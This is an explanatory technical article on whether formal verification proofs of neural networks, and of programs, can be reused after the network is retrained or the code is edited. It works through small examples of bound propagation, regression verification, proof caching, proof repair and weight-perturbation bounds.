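# Reusing verification results when a neural network is retrained or fine-tuned

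## What does a neural network proof establish, and what does it leave behind?

Neural network verification tries to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Unlike testing, which can only sample that set, a proof covers all of it, but the proof holds only for a network with particular weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers keep changing networks by retraining them on new data, fine-tuning them for narrower tasks, or shrinking them to reduce the computation they need. After each change, the existing proof applies only to the old network. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) criticized existing verifiers for starting over after even a slight change, and wrote that developers fall back on test accuracy as a result. Whether some of the earlier work can be reused for the new network depends on what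 a verifier computes while constructing a proof.

### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases and, except in the last layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Verification researchers most often study networks in which that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each such unit, called a neuron, is active when its input is positive, which it outputs unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero.

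Once we know which neurons are active, the network reduces to a single linear function, which is easy to analyse, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A property has the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition". The condition is usually a linear inequality on the outputs, and the margin is the amount by which it holds at the worst input in the region. The most common property is local robustness, which means that the network assigns the same class to every input that differs from a chosen input by at most δ in each coordinate. Larger regions take longer to verify. At one input that Katz and colleagues tried, their solver proved robustness for δ = 0.01 in 6 seconds but needed 14,560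 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1.

Other properties are global, meaning they cover a whole range of operating conditions rather than the surroundings of one example. The standard ones concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

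Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the other aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The third requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and closing. The solver showed that the eighth was false by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain that network. But the solver had already proved the third and fourth properties for the same network, and those proofs would not cover the retrained version.

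### A small network, worked in full

Bound propagation pushes the whole input region through the network at once and tracks the values that can result, since a verifier cannot run infinitely many inputs one by one. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) used it to train robust classifiers. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the top of each input range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative; the lower bound uses the opposite ends. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

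Here is a network small enough to verify by hand, a close relative of the one with which Katz and colleagues explain their solver:

- The input x lies in [−1, 1].
- The two hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x).
- The output is o = h1 + h2.
- The property is that o is at most 1.5.

The network computes the absolute value of x, so o never exceeds 1 and the property is true. Both x and −x range over [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 each range over [0, 1], and interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for their sum. Because this interval extends above 1.5, the verifier cannot prove the property. No input produces an output above 1.5, so the verifier cannot find a counterexample either, and it returns "unknown".

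The bound is loose because the box around the hidden layer includes the point h1 = 1, h2 = 1. No x produces that point, since whenever one neuron is positive, the other is zero. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of correlations as the reason interval bounds often become useless on deep networks. The loss begins at unstable neurons, whose computed input range crosses zero. A stable neuron is either always active or always inactive on the region, so it behaves as a linear function. Both neurons in the example are unstable on [−1, 1].

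One remedy is branch and bound: split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. Splitting the input range at 0 gives two.

- For x in [−1, 0], the input to h1 is never positive, so h1 = 0. The input to h2 lies in [0, 1], and so does h2. The output is at most 1.
- For x in [0, 1], the roles are reversed. h1 lies in [0, 1], h2 = 0, and the output is again at most 1.

Every neuron is now stable in each case, and the two cases cover the whole input range, which completes the proof with a margin of 0.5. The proof took three bounding calls, one for the full range and one for each half.

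Real verifiers also use tighter bounds than intervals. Linear relaxation encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines, so the bounds still depend on the input. In the example, the upper lines are h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and h2 ≤ −0.5x + 0.5. Adding them cancels x and gives o ≤ 1 without splitting. On larger networks, even these bounds are often too loose, so the verifier still has to split. The example uses intervals so that there is a search tree to examine.

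### From bounds to a verdict

Branch and bound keeps a list of unsolved cases. It computes bounds for each one, removes those it can prove, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and splits whatever remains. The splits form a search tree, whose leaves are the settled cases. A split can divide the input region, as above, or fix one unstable neuron as active or inactive. Neuron splits suit images, which have too many input dimensions to divide. However, *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying networks inside feedback controllers, notes that naive neuron splits may not tighten the bounds. In the example, fixing h1 as active implies x ≥ 0, but if the calculation for h2 doesn't use that fact, h2 still ranges over [0, 1] and the total is still 2. Modern tools therefore include each split's condition in the bound calculation.

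A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends in a proof or a counterexample. Branch and bound can do this for a ReLU network because, after enough neuron splits, each remaining case is linear. An incomplete verifier computes bounds and may return "unknown". Incomplete verifiers are faster, and complete verifiers run them as a subroutine on every case.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that both kinds took part in the field's annual contest. Three tools settled all 186 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with a property, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per pairing. In 2017, Katz and colleagues' solver had taken more than four and a half days on the first property alone, and it still timed out on four of the 45 networks. A deliberately simple entry, which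 searched for counterexamples and then tried bounds without splitting, managed 54 of the 139 proofs. So most of the true ACAS Xu properties need more than one pass of bounds, and proving them normally produces a search tree.

Network size alone is less of a barrier than it used to be. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. But much smaller networks can still be hard to verify. On six such classifiers, trained specifically to be robust, the same tool left 2,994 of 60,000 local robustness questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. Those timeouts alone took about 830 hours of computing, and a developer who changes the weights and starts over can expect a similar computing time.

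### What remains after the run

A finished run can leave behind a good deal more than the word "verified".

| Item | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The property holds, or an input that violates it | o ≤ 1.5 holds on [−1, 1] |
| Margin | The gap between the proved bound and the limit | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Inner-layer bounds | The range of each neuron, overall or in one case | Overall, h1 and h2 in [0, 1]; for x ≤ 0, h1 = 0 and h2 in [0, 1] |
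| Search tree | The splits, and the cases they led to | One split at x = 0, two leaves |
| Learned conflicts | Combinations of neuron states that cannot contain a violation | With h1 inactive, o > 1.5 is impossible |
| Templates | Inner-layer regions from which the rest of the network is proved safe | h1 in [0, 0.5] and h2 in [0, 1] |

A learned conflict keeps the solver from exploring a combination it has already ruled out. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) derives such conflicts from the proofs of cases already closed. A template is made by enlarging a proved region for as long as the proof still holds (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*). The template in the table starts from the left-hand case, where h1 = 0 and h2 is in [0, 1], and lets h1 grow until the sum reaches exactly 1.5. Any later calculation whose hidden-layer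 box fits inside that region can stop there, provided the rest of the network is the same.

Not every run produces all six. An incomplete verifier that succeeds in one pass has no search tree, and many tools discard their working once they reach a verdict. Without that working, the verdict is harder to check, which matters even if nobody plans to change the network, because verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded floating-point numbers, so a result with almost no margin deserves some suspicion.

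*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that verifiers supply certificates that a small, separate program can check. This is easy for a false property, since anyone can run the counterexample through the network. For a true property, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a certificate that copies the whole search tree and attaches a short algebraic argument to each leaf. Such a certificate can be very large because, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns, the number of splits may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues counted only a handful of verifiers that produced proofs, and the competition's organisers still regard requiring them as a longer-term goal. A competition instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, with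 no slot for an earlier proof. Anyone who wants to reuse a proof record will usually have to set up the verifier to save it before starting the run.

### How far the weights move

How useful such a record is later depends on how the network's weights change. Common kinds of update differ in how many weights they change and by how much.

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits. It changes nearly all of them, but only slightly, because rounding to the nearest multiple of a step s changes a weight by at most s/2. Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each pruned weight changes by its full magnitude, which is small if the method removes the smallest weights first. Both methods aim to keep the network doing the same task.

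Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights. It may change all of them or only a chosen few, and the new weights often stay close to the old ones, but only a limit imposed by the developer guarantees this. Repair aims to correct known mistakes. Some methods edit a few weights or a single layer, by as much as the correction requires, while others fine-tune on the inputs that the network got wrong. Full retraining can change every weight by any amount. If it starts from new random values, there is no reason to expect a neuron to play the same role as the neuron in the same position in the old network, even when the two networks have the same architecture and similar accuracy.

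For the example, suppose that a round of fine-tuning produces this updated network:

- h1 = ReLU(1.1x)
- h2 = ReLU(−0.9x)
- o = h1 + 1.2 h2

The input range and the property stay the same. Three of the four weights have changed, two by 0.1 and one by 0.2. At x = 1 the output is now 1.1, so the old bound of 1 for the right-hand case is false for the updated network, although the output at that input is still well below the property's limit of 1.5.

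## How are proofs about programs reused when the code changes?

A proof about a program covers one version of the source code, and the code keeps changing, so programmers faced the problem of reuse long before anyone verified neural networks. Researchers have developed two main ways to avoid starting again. The first is to prove that the new version behaves like the old one, so that whatever was true of the old version's results is also true of the new version's. This method now has a counterpart for neural networks. The second is to save the verifier's results for the old version and reuse the parts that the edit did not affect. In proof assistants, where people write much of the proof by hand, someone also has to repair the proof after a change, though tools can now make some of the repairs.

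### Proving that two versions agree

Strichman and Godlin set out the first approach in *Regression Verification* (2005). They borrowed the idea from regression testing, in which programmers run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences in the output. Programmers don't have to write down what the program should do, which Strichman and Godlin thought unrealistic for industrial code beyond simple assertions. Regression verification keeps this advantage but covers every input.

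The usual goal is to prove partial equivalence, which means that the two versions return the same output whenever they receive the same input and both terminate. An ordinary verifier can attempt this if someone writes a short program that passes one arbitrary input to both versions and asserts that the results are equal. But the verifier then makes no use of the similarity between the versions, so if both call the same complicated function, it analyses that function twice.

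To avoid this problem, the verifier replaces every call to the shared function with a call to an uninterpreted function, a symbol U whose only assumed property is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Global variables that the function reads count as inputs, and those it writes count as outputs. A proof that holds for an arbitrary U also holds for the real function.

Recursive functions need more care. They call themselves, and the verifier has not yet proved that the two versions match. The proof rule lets it assume a match for the inner calls:

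- Assume that the recursive calls in the two versions return the same value whenever they receive the same arguments.
- Prove from this that the two function bodies return the same value on every input.
- Conclude that the two functions are partially equivalent.

This is an ordinary induction, although it looks circular. A run that terminates contains only finitely many nested calls. The innermost calls make no recursive calls, so the second step proves that they match without using the assumption. Each outer call then relies on calls that already match. The rule follows the pattern of Tony Hoare's 1971 rule for single recursive procedures, as Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) explain in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*.

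Suppose a programmer rewrites a function that adds up the integers from 1 to n:

- Old version: if n ≤ 0, return 0; otherwise return old(n − 1) + n.
- New version: if n < 1, return 0; otherwise set m = n − 1 and return new(m) + m + 1.

The verifier replaces both recursive calls with U. For n ≤ 0 both versions return 0, since n ≤ 0 and n < 1 mean the same thing for integers. For n ≥ 1 the old body returns U(n − 1) + n. The new body returns U(m) + m + 1 with m = n − 1, which is also U(n − 1) + n. This proves the two functions equivalent without deriving the formula they compute, n(n + 1)/2. If an earlier proof showed that the old version never returns a negative number, that result also holds for the new version.

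The Regression Verification Tool (RVT) applies this rule to C programs. It first turns loops into recursive functions, then replaces the recursive calls. The resulting code has no loops or recursion, so the check is decidable, and RVT passes it to CBMC, an existing verifier for C. RVT works from the bottom up through the call graph, the record of which functions call which. Each time it proves a pair of functions equivalent, it replaces both with the same uninterpreted function before checking their callers.

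In a later journal article with the same main title, *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman gave three reasons why equivalence should be easier to prove than ordinary correctness. Nobody has to write a specification, the problem splits naturally into pairs of functions, and the assumption needed for loops and recursion is available from the start. In the example, that assumption was that equal arguments give equal results. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a new version equivalent to the old one has the same mistakes. A partial equivalence proof also doesn't show whether the new version terminates.

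### Versions that do not run in step

The ready-made assumption fails on some simple rewrites. In an example from *Automating Regression Verification* (Felsing, Grebing and colleagues, 2014), the new version of the same summing function takes a second argument, s, to hold a running total. If n ≤ 0, the new version returns s; otherwise it returns new(n − 1, n + s). To add up the numbers to 5, the old version calls old(4) and adds 5 to the result, while the new version calls new(4, 5), which calls new(3, 9), and so on. The final answers agree when s starts at 0, but the inner calls return different values, so RVT cannot prove the two versions equivalent.

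Their own tool, REVE, searches for a relation between the two runs, called a coupling predicate, that it can prove by induction. Here the relation is old(n) + s = new(n, s). If it holds for n − 1, then new(n, s) = new(n − 1, n + s) = old(n − 1) + n + s = old(n) + s, so it holds for n too. Setting s = 0 gives the equivalence. Using the solver Eldarica, REVE found the relation and finished the proof in 3.3 seconds. Of 23 pairs of equivalent programs, REVE proved 20 equivalent and RVT proved eight. The programs were tiny, though, with at most 53 lines across both versions, and for one pair the researchers first had to rewrite a loop by hand.

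*SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft tool of the same name that compares programs and displays the differences in behaviour it finds. The tool can handle several languages because it works on Boogie, an intermediate language into which other tools translate C, C# and x86 machine code.

Sayedoff and Strichman extended RVT to pairs of functions that make recursive calls on different arguments. They compare two functions that compute Fibonacci numbers. One calls itself on n − 1 and n − 2, and the other calls itself twice on n − 2 and once on n − 3. For n = 4, the first makes calls on 3 and 2, and the second on 2 and 1, so the second has no call to match the first's call on 3. Expanding the call on n − 1 once replaces it with calls on n − 2 and n − 3, after which both versions make calls on the same set of arguments. Their method searches for such an expansion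 automatically. It checks small inputs separately (n ≤ 3 in this case), because one version may stop while the other still makes a recursive call.

No expansion helps if one version sums an array from front to back and the other from back to front, even though the two are equivalent. A failed proof attempt therefore doesn't mean that the program's behaviour has changed.

### When the new version is supposed to differ

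A developer who fixes a bug wants to know whether the fix changed anything that other code relies on. A check for full equivalence cannot answer this, because a fix that works makes the new version behave differently from the old one. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this question that uses a language model to supply the specifications it needs.

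In their example, a function called `shrink` should reduce both the width and the height of a box by 2. The old version reduces only the width, and the new version fixes this. Another function, `usable_width`, calls `shrink` and reads only the width. Comparing the whole box would report the fix as a difference, so the language model generates a contract, a partial specification of `shrink`, which requires the new width to equal the old width minus 2 and leaves the height open. The verifier checks that the old `shrink` satisfies this contract. It then replaces the old function with the contract, analyzes the new function in full, and compares only the widths.

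An incorrect contract from the language model can't lead to a false proof, because the verifier rejects any contract that the old code violates. A contract that is true but too vague also can't lead to a false proof, but it makes the comparison fail, so the tool misses a proof. On EqBench-C, a public collection of program pairs, the tool produced no false proofs of equivalence and exposed nine pairs mislabeled as equivalent. Charalambous and colleagues leave to future work regressions in which the new version runs forever on an input where the old version stopped.

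### Saving the verifier's working

In the second strategy, the verifier checks the property on the new version using results from the old run, and the two versions do not have to agree. Which results it can safely reuse depends on their type.

Many software verifiers replace the program with a simplified model that tracks only whether certain facts, called predicates, are true at each point. If the model contains a violation that the real program cannot produce, the verifier adds predicates and tries again. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Finding the right predicates takes much of the effort, so precision reuse starts the new run with the predicates that the old run ended with. This is safe after any edit because the predicates determine only what the verifier tracks, and it still checks every step on the new code. Poorly chosen predicates waste time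 but don't make the result wrong.

He, Yu and Cai (2018), in *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR*, saved something stronger: summaries of what each function does. Their example is a function `inc(a, sign)`, which returns a + 1 if `sign` is nonzero and a − 1 otherwise. The first run produces two summaries:

- If `sign` is nonzero, the result is greater than a.
- If `sign` is zero, the result is not greater than a.

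A programmer then rewrites the main program so that it sets `y = inc(x, flag)` if `flag` is nonzero and `x = inc(y, flag)` otherwise. The program must never end with x > y. The first summary gives y > x in the first case, and the second summary gives x ≤ y in the second, which proves the property without analyzing `inc` again. Unlike a set of predicates, a summary is a statement about the code, so it may become false when the code changes. The tool therefore keeps a summary only if the source text of the function and everything it calls, directly or indirectly, is unchanged.

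He and colleagues tested this on 89 Linux device drivers, with five altered versions of each. Verifying the 445 altered versions took 670.4 seconds without reuse and 460.2 seconds with it, a saving of 31.4%. The largest saving for a single driver was 87.5%, but verification became slightly slower for 17 of the 89. The saved summaries for each driver took up at most 774 kilobytes. A mutation program made the alterations at random, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of the savings on kernel developers' real edits.

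Model checkers, which explore the states a program can reach, can similarly reuse their earlier exploration. Regression model checking compares the two versions and skips states from which the program can't reach changed code.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, caches verification results so that it can give feedback while the programmer types. *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2014) describes how it decides what to check again. Dafny computes a checksum for each function, each method and each method's specification, ignoring details such as comments. It then combines each checksum with those of everything the item depends on. If the combined checksum hasn't changed, Dafny reuses the old result.

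Leino and Wüstholz's example has a function P that always returns true, a method Foo whose specification guarantees P, and an empty method Bar. When the programmer adds a call to Foo inside Bar, Dafny verifies only Bar again. When the programmer changes P to return false, Dafny verifies everything again, including Foo, even though Foo's text has not changed. Leino and Wüstholz give no timings, but they report that users found caching the most useful of the new features. They also describe a related scheme in Why3, a verification system that passes its proof obligations to many solvers. Why3 matches old obligations to new ones, which kept more than 100 program proofs working for over two years as the programs and solvers changed.

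Demanded abstract interpretation applies the same kind of bookkeeping to single program points. The analyser records which intermediate results depend on which statements. When a statement is edited, the analyser invalidates the results that depend on it and recomputes each one only when a later query needs it. At Facebook, Peter O'Hearn and colleagues ran an analyser called Infer on each proposed code change and reported problems to the programmer during code review. O'Hearn named this practice continuous reasoning. Infer summarises each procedure separately, so it can analyse a change without reanalysing the whole codebase.

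AI agents now edit code too, and each edit may need a new check. *Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) applies proof reuse to the low-level code that runs AI models on graphics processors. It organises programs into templates, each a family of programs with the conditions under which all of them are correct. One template multiplies matrices by copying blocks of them into S slots of fast memory and loading P blocks ahead of time. No block gets overwritten too early if P ≤ S − 2 + β, where β is 1 if the program waits for all its threads after each computation and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier proves this once for the whole family. With S = 3 and P = 2, a program that waits satisfies the inequality and needs no new proof. If an edit removes the wait, the inequality becomes 2 ≤ 1 and the check fails.

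When a template itself changes, Ding and Shang keep the proofs whose premises are unchanged. Reuse made checking 2.51 times faster on a prepared chain of five steps that turns a matrix multiplication into detailed code. On real edits by an AI agent, checking was only 1.25 times faster, which saved about a fifth of the time.

### Repairing proofs that people wrote

Proof assistants such as Coq (since renamed Rocq) can establish much stronger properties than automatic verifiers, but people have to guide the proof. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes how much work this takes. The first correctness proofs for one operating system kernel took about 20 person-years, and by 2014 the specifications and proof scripts ran to 480,000 lines. Redoing proofs on this scale after each change would be impractical, but even seemingly unrelated changes can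 break them.

*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how changing a definition can break proofs. A list in Coq is either empty or an element placed in front of another list, and the definition has one constructor for each. Swapping the order of the two constructors does not change the lists themselves. But a proof by induction on lists has one case per constructor, in the order of the definition, so existing scripts now apply the argument for the empty list to the wrong case. The paper's example is a six-line proof that reversing two joined lists gives the reversed second list followed by the reversed first. The six lines have 720 possible orders, and even the right order fails unless the variable names that the script uses in each case are also swapped.

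Their tool, Pumpkin Pi, transforms proof terms instead of editing scripts directly. A proof term is the fully detailed, regularly structured proof that Coq compiles from a script. The tool needs a type equivalence, a pair of functions that convert old values to new ones and back without losing anything. For the swapped list, it finds both functions and proves that each undoes the other. It then replaces every old constructor and induction step with its new counterpart, and turns the result back into a readable script. A single command can repair Coq's entire standard list module.

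The equivalence can also be less trivial. In *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences*, Plante, Paul and colleagues (2027) replace a representation of the natural numbers that builds each number from zero by repeatedly adding 1. The new representation stores binary digits, which is more efficient. Repair rewrites the old proof so that it refers only to binary numbers. A quicker fix would be to convert every binary number back to the old form and apply the old proof, but the library would then always depend on the old definition. The binary type has no constructor for "add 1", so somebody has to supply a function that does the same job.

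Plante and colleagues proved that the information Pumpkin Pi needs for such a repair is equivalent to an isomorphism between two algebras. One algebra consists of the old type and its building operations, and the other consists of the new type and its matching operations. The isomorphism is a reversible translation under which adding 1 and then translating gives the same result as translating and then adding 1. They also showed that repair doesn't need univalence, an axiom that the theory in earlier work relied on. Similar tools could therefore be built for proof assistants that are incompatible with the axiom, such as Lean.

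This kind of repair therefore handles changes in how a program represents its data better than changes in what the program does. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (Viola, Fan and Ringer, 2025) extends it to some changes of behaviour. One example replaces a queue stored as one list with a faster queue stored as two. Several pairs of lists can represent the same queue, so there is no one-to-one translation between the versions unless the repair tool treats those pairs as equal.

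Some edits make the central idea of a proof false. Shengyi Wang encountered this in CertiGC, a verified garbage collector (the part of a program that frees memory no longer in use). The original proof assumed that older objects in memory never point to younger ones. That assumption failed once programs could modify existing objects, just as the old bound of 1 fails for the fine-tuned network in the worked example. Translating the old proof could not help, because the new proof needed a different invariant (a condition that every step of the program preserves).

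In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, Wang (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the replacement condition, that every pointer from an older object to a younger one must appear in a list that the collector consults. Wang judged this condition to be right, and Codex then did much of the work of rebuilding the proof around it. The final theorem still concluded that a collection preserves the structure of all the data the program can reach. But a late audit found the old assumption still in one of the specifications, where it would have excluded the programs that the new version was meant to handle. Coq's checker did not flag it, because a theorem with an unnecessary assumption can still be valid. Wang did not measure whether the agent saved time.

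### When reuse pays

Reuse works best when the edit is small and the old proof took a long time. Felsing and colleagues argue that the effort needed to prove two versions equivalent depends mainly on how much they differ, and they don't expect automatic success when a programmer replaces a whole algorithm, such as one sorting method with another. Unchanged code also adds to the proof time. When they embedded one pair of programs in longer, otherwise identical ones, the proof time rose from 3.9 seconds at 22 lines to 8.0 seconds at 42. Loading and searching old results takes time too. In the driver experiment, the five programs where reuse did worst had all taken less than half a second to verify the first time.

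Proofs are also easier to reuse if functions have their own specifications. Without them, a changed function can affect the proof of every function above it in the call graph. Strichman and Godlin tried to contain this problem by proving that some edited functions still behaved as before. In Dafny, a caller's proof depends only on the specification of the method it calls, so a programmer can rewrite the method's body without redoing any caller's proof, as long as the new body satisfies the old specification. Somebody has to write these specifications, so this kind of reuse could become more common if language models draft them and verifiers check them.

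Finally, the tool needs a dependency graph that shows what an edit can affect. If the graph omits a real dependency, the tool may keep a result that is no longer true. An unnecessary dependency only makes verification slower, so tools include too many rather than too few. He and colleagues, for example, discard the summaries of any function whose text has changed, even if it still does the same thing, because comparing text is much faster than proving equivalence. The graph saves work only if most edits affect a small part of it. When P changed, Dafny had to verify its whole example again, and a change to the first layer of a neural network can likewise affect every layer after it.

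## Why does retraining invalidate a network's earlier guarantees?

The old guarantee covers only the old weights. The same property may still be true of the updated network, but the effort needed to prove it again varies a great deal. Program proofs are easiest to reuse after a small edit to code whose parts have their own specifications and few dependents, and further training of a neural network usually meets none of these conditions.

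### Weight changes compared with code edits

Ugare and colleagues contrast program commits, which usually touch a small part of a large codebase, with network updates, most of which alter weights in one or many layers. Updates change so many weights because gradient training calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A weight stays the same only if its gradient is zero or the step is so small that rounding removes it.

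The clearest measurements come from language models, although these are far larger than the networks that complete verifiers handle. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after further training and counted the stored 16-bit weights that had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left 0.6% to 18.8% of them unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, left 36% to 92% unchanged.

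Reinforcement learning appears to change only a small share of a model's weights, but Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found the changes spread evenly over nearly all the weight matrices. Rounding also hides many changes. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, tracked a model with 30 billion parameters whose trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. Each update changed more than 99% of that copy, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the 16-bit weights that the model runs on. Even so, about 94% of the 16-bit weight arrays contained at least one change. A proof would concern the 16-bit weights, so most weights would count as unchanged after an update, but a tool that skipped only unchanged layers could skip almost none.

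Networks also lack inner specifications like those that protect a Dafny method's callers. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) study networks for automated driving and try to reuse the inner-layer regions from an earlier proof, but these regions are by-products of that proof rather than requirements the network was trained to meet. The proof might rely on a hidden neuron staying below 1, but retraining doesn't enforce that limit. If the neuron's value rises to 1.1, the old proof no longer applies, even if the network is still safe.

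Each neuron in a fully connected network feeds every neuron in the next layer, so a dependency graph would mark nearly everything as affected by retraining. However, if a developer freezes the early layers and trains only the last ones, all the bounds for the frozen layers remain valid.

Regression verification in its usual form cannot preserve the old guarantee either, because it requires the two versions to return equal results, and a fine-tuned network returns slightly different numbers on almost every input.

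Ugare and colleagues mention that networks are easier than programs in one respect, because a weight update doesn't affect control flow. The updated network performs the same multiplications in the same order, and the update can't cause an infinite loop. But the weights also determine which ReLU neurons are active, and a verifier treats each of those neurons as a case distinction, much like an if-statement.

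### A worst-case bound on the change in output

The change is not local, but a developer might hope that it is small. If it moves the output by less than the margin, the guarantee still holds without new verification.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this kind for ReLU networks without biases. They wanted to explain why networks perform well on data they were not trained on, but the bound applies to any weight change. It uses the spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose the network has weight matrices W₁ to W_d, and an update adds U₁ to U_d to them. One step of their proof gives, for every input x:

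change in output ≤ [ ∏(‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Uᵢ‖) − ∏‖Wᵢ‖ ] × |x|

The derivation goes layer by layer. Let P be the product of the old norms up to a given layer, and Q the product of the sums ‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Uᵢ‖ up to the same layer.

- ReLU never lengthens a vector and never moves two vectors further apart. The old network's values at this layer therefore have length at most P|x|.
- Suppose the two networks differ by at most (Q − P)|x| at this layer. This is true at the input, where both products are 1 and the difference is 0.
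- Let the next layer have norm w and change u. It stretches the existing difference by at most w + u, and the change itself adds at most uP|x|.
- The new difference is at most (w + u)(Q − P) + uP = (w + u)Q − wP, times |x|. This is the same formula, one layer further on.

If each layer of a 20-layer network changes by 1% of its norm, the output changes by at most about 22% of the product of the layers' norms and the length of the input, since 1.01²⁰ − 1 is about 0.22. Neyshabur and colleagues state a simpler but looser bound, which gives 54%.

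The 22% change is relative to the product of the norms, which usually far exceeds the real output. The two are equal only if the vector entering each layer points exactly in the direction that layer stretches most, and ReLU sets no values to zero. Suppose each of the 20 matrices has norm 2 but leaves the length of a typical vector roughly unchanged. The output is then about as long as the input, while the product of the norms is 2²⁰, or about a million. The bound therefore allows the output to change by some 230,000 times the length of the input, which is far larger than any realistic margin. For most real networks, the bound is true but too loose to be useful. It becomes informative if the norms stay close to 1, as Neyshabur and colleagues point out, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

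This bound is too loose to prove the property even for the two-layer example from earlier. The original network is h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), o = h1 + h2. Each layer has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, although the output never exceeds 1. Fine-tuning changed the network to h1 = ReLU(1.1x), h2 = ReLU(−0.9x), o = h1 + 1.2 h2. The changes to the two layers have norms of about 0.141 and 0.2, so the formula gives (1.414 + 0.141)(1.414 + 0.2) − 2, or about 0.511. Adding this to the old maximum of 1 gives 1.511, just over the limit of 1.5, even though the output actually changes by at most 0.1.

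Later work has refined the formula without removing the product. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much the gap between two class scores can change when every weight in one layer can move by a set amount. The bound improves on earlier work by using the actual values that enter the changed layer for a given input, but it still multiplies by a norm for every hidden layer after it. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) calls the 2017 bound essential to this line of work, and criticizes analyses based on spectral norms because they make it hard to exploit any structure in the weights.

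An old guarantee is much easier to reuse if only the last layer changes, because the old proof then supplies the relevant numbers. Ugare and colleagues show that the old search tree still proves the property if the size of the change is at most the proved margin divided by the largest possible length of the last hidden layer's values. (A further factor accounts for how the property weights the outputs; here it is 1.) In the original example, the margin is 0.5 and the hidden values have length at most 1 in both leaves of the tree, so any change of size up to 0.5 in the two output weights is safe. Raising one of them from 1 to 1.2 is well within this limit, but raising it to 1.6 is not. This result doesn't cover the fine-tuned network, whose first layer also changed.

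### What can happen to the property and its proof

After an update, the property may fail, it may hold but the old proof steps no longer prove it, or it may hold and the old steps still prove it once the verifier recomputes the numbers. The table shows an update of the example for each outcome. The property is still that o is at most 1.5 for x in [−1, 1], and the old steps split the input range at 0 and compute interval bounds on each half.

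| Outcome | Updated network | Bound from the old steps | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property fails | h1 = ReLU(1.1x), h2 = ReLU(−0.9x), o = 1.6 h1 + 1.2 h2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Property holds, old steps too weak | h1 = ReLU(x + 0.3), h2 = ReLU(−x + 0.3), o = h1 + h2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Property holds, old steps still work | h1 = ReLU(1.1x), h2 = ReLU(−0.9x), o = h1 + 1.2 h2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

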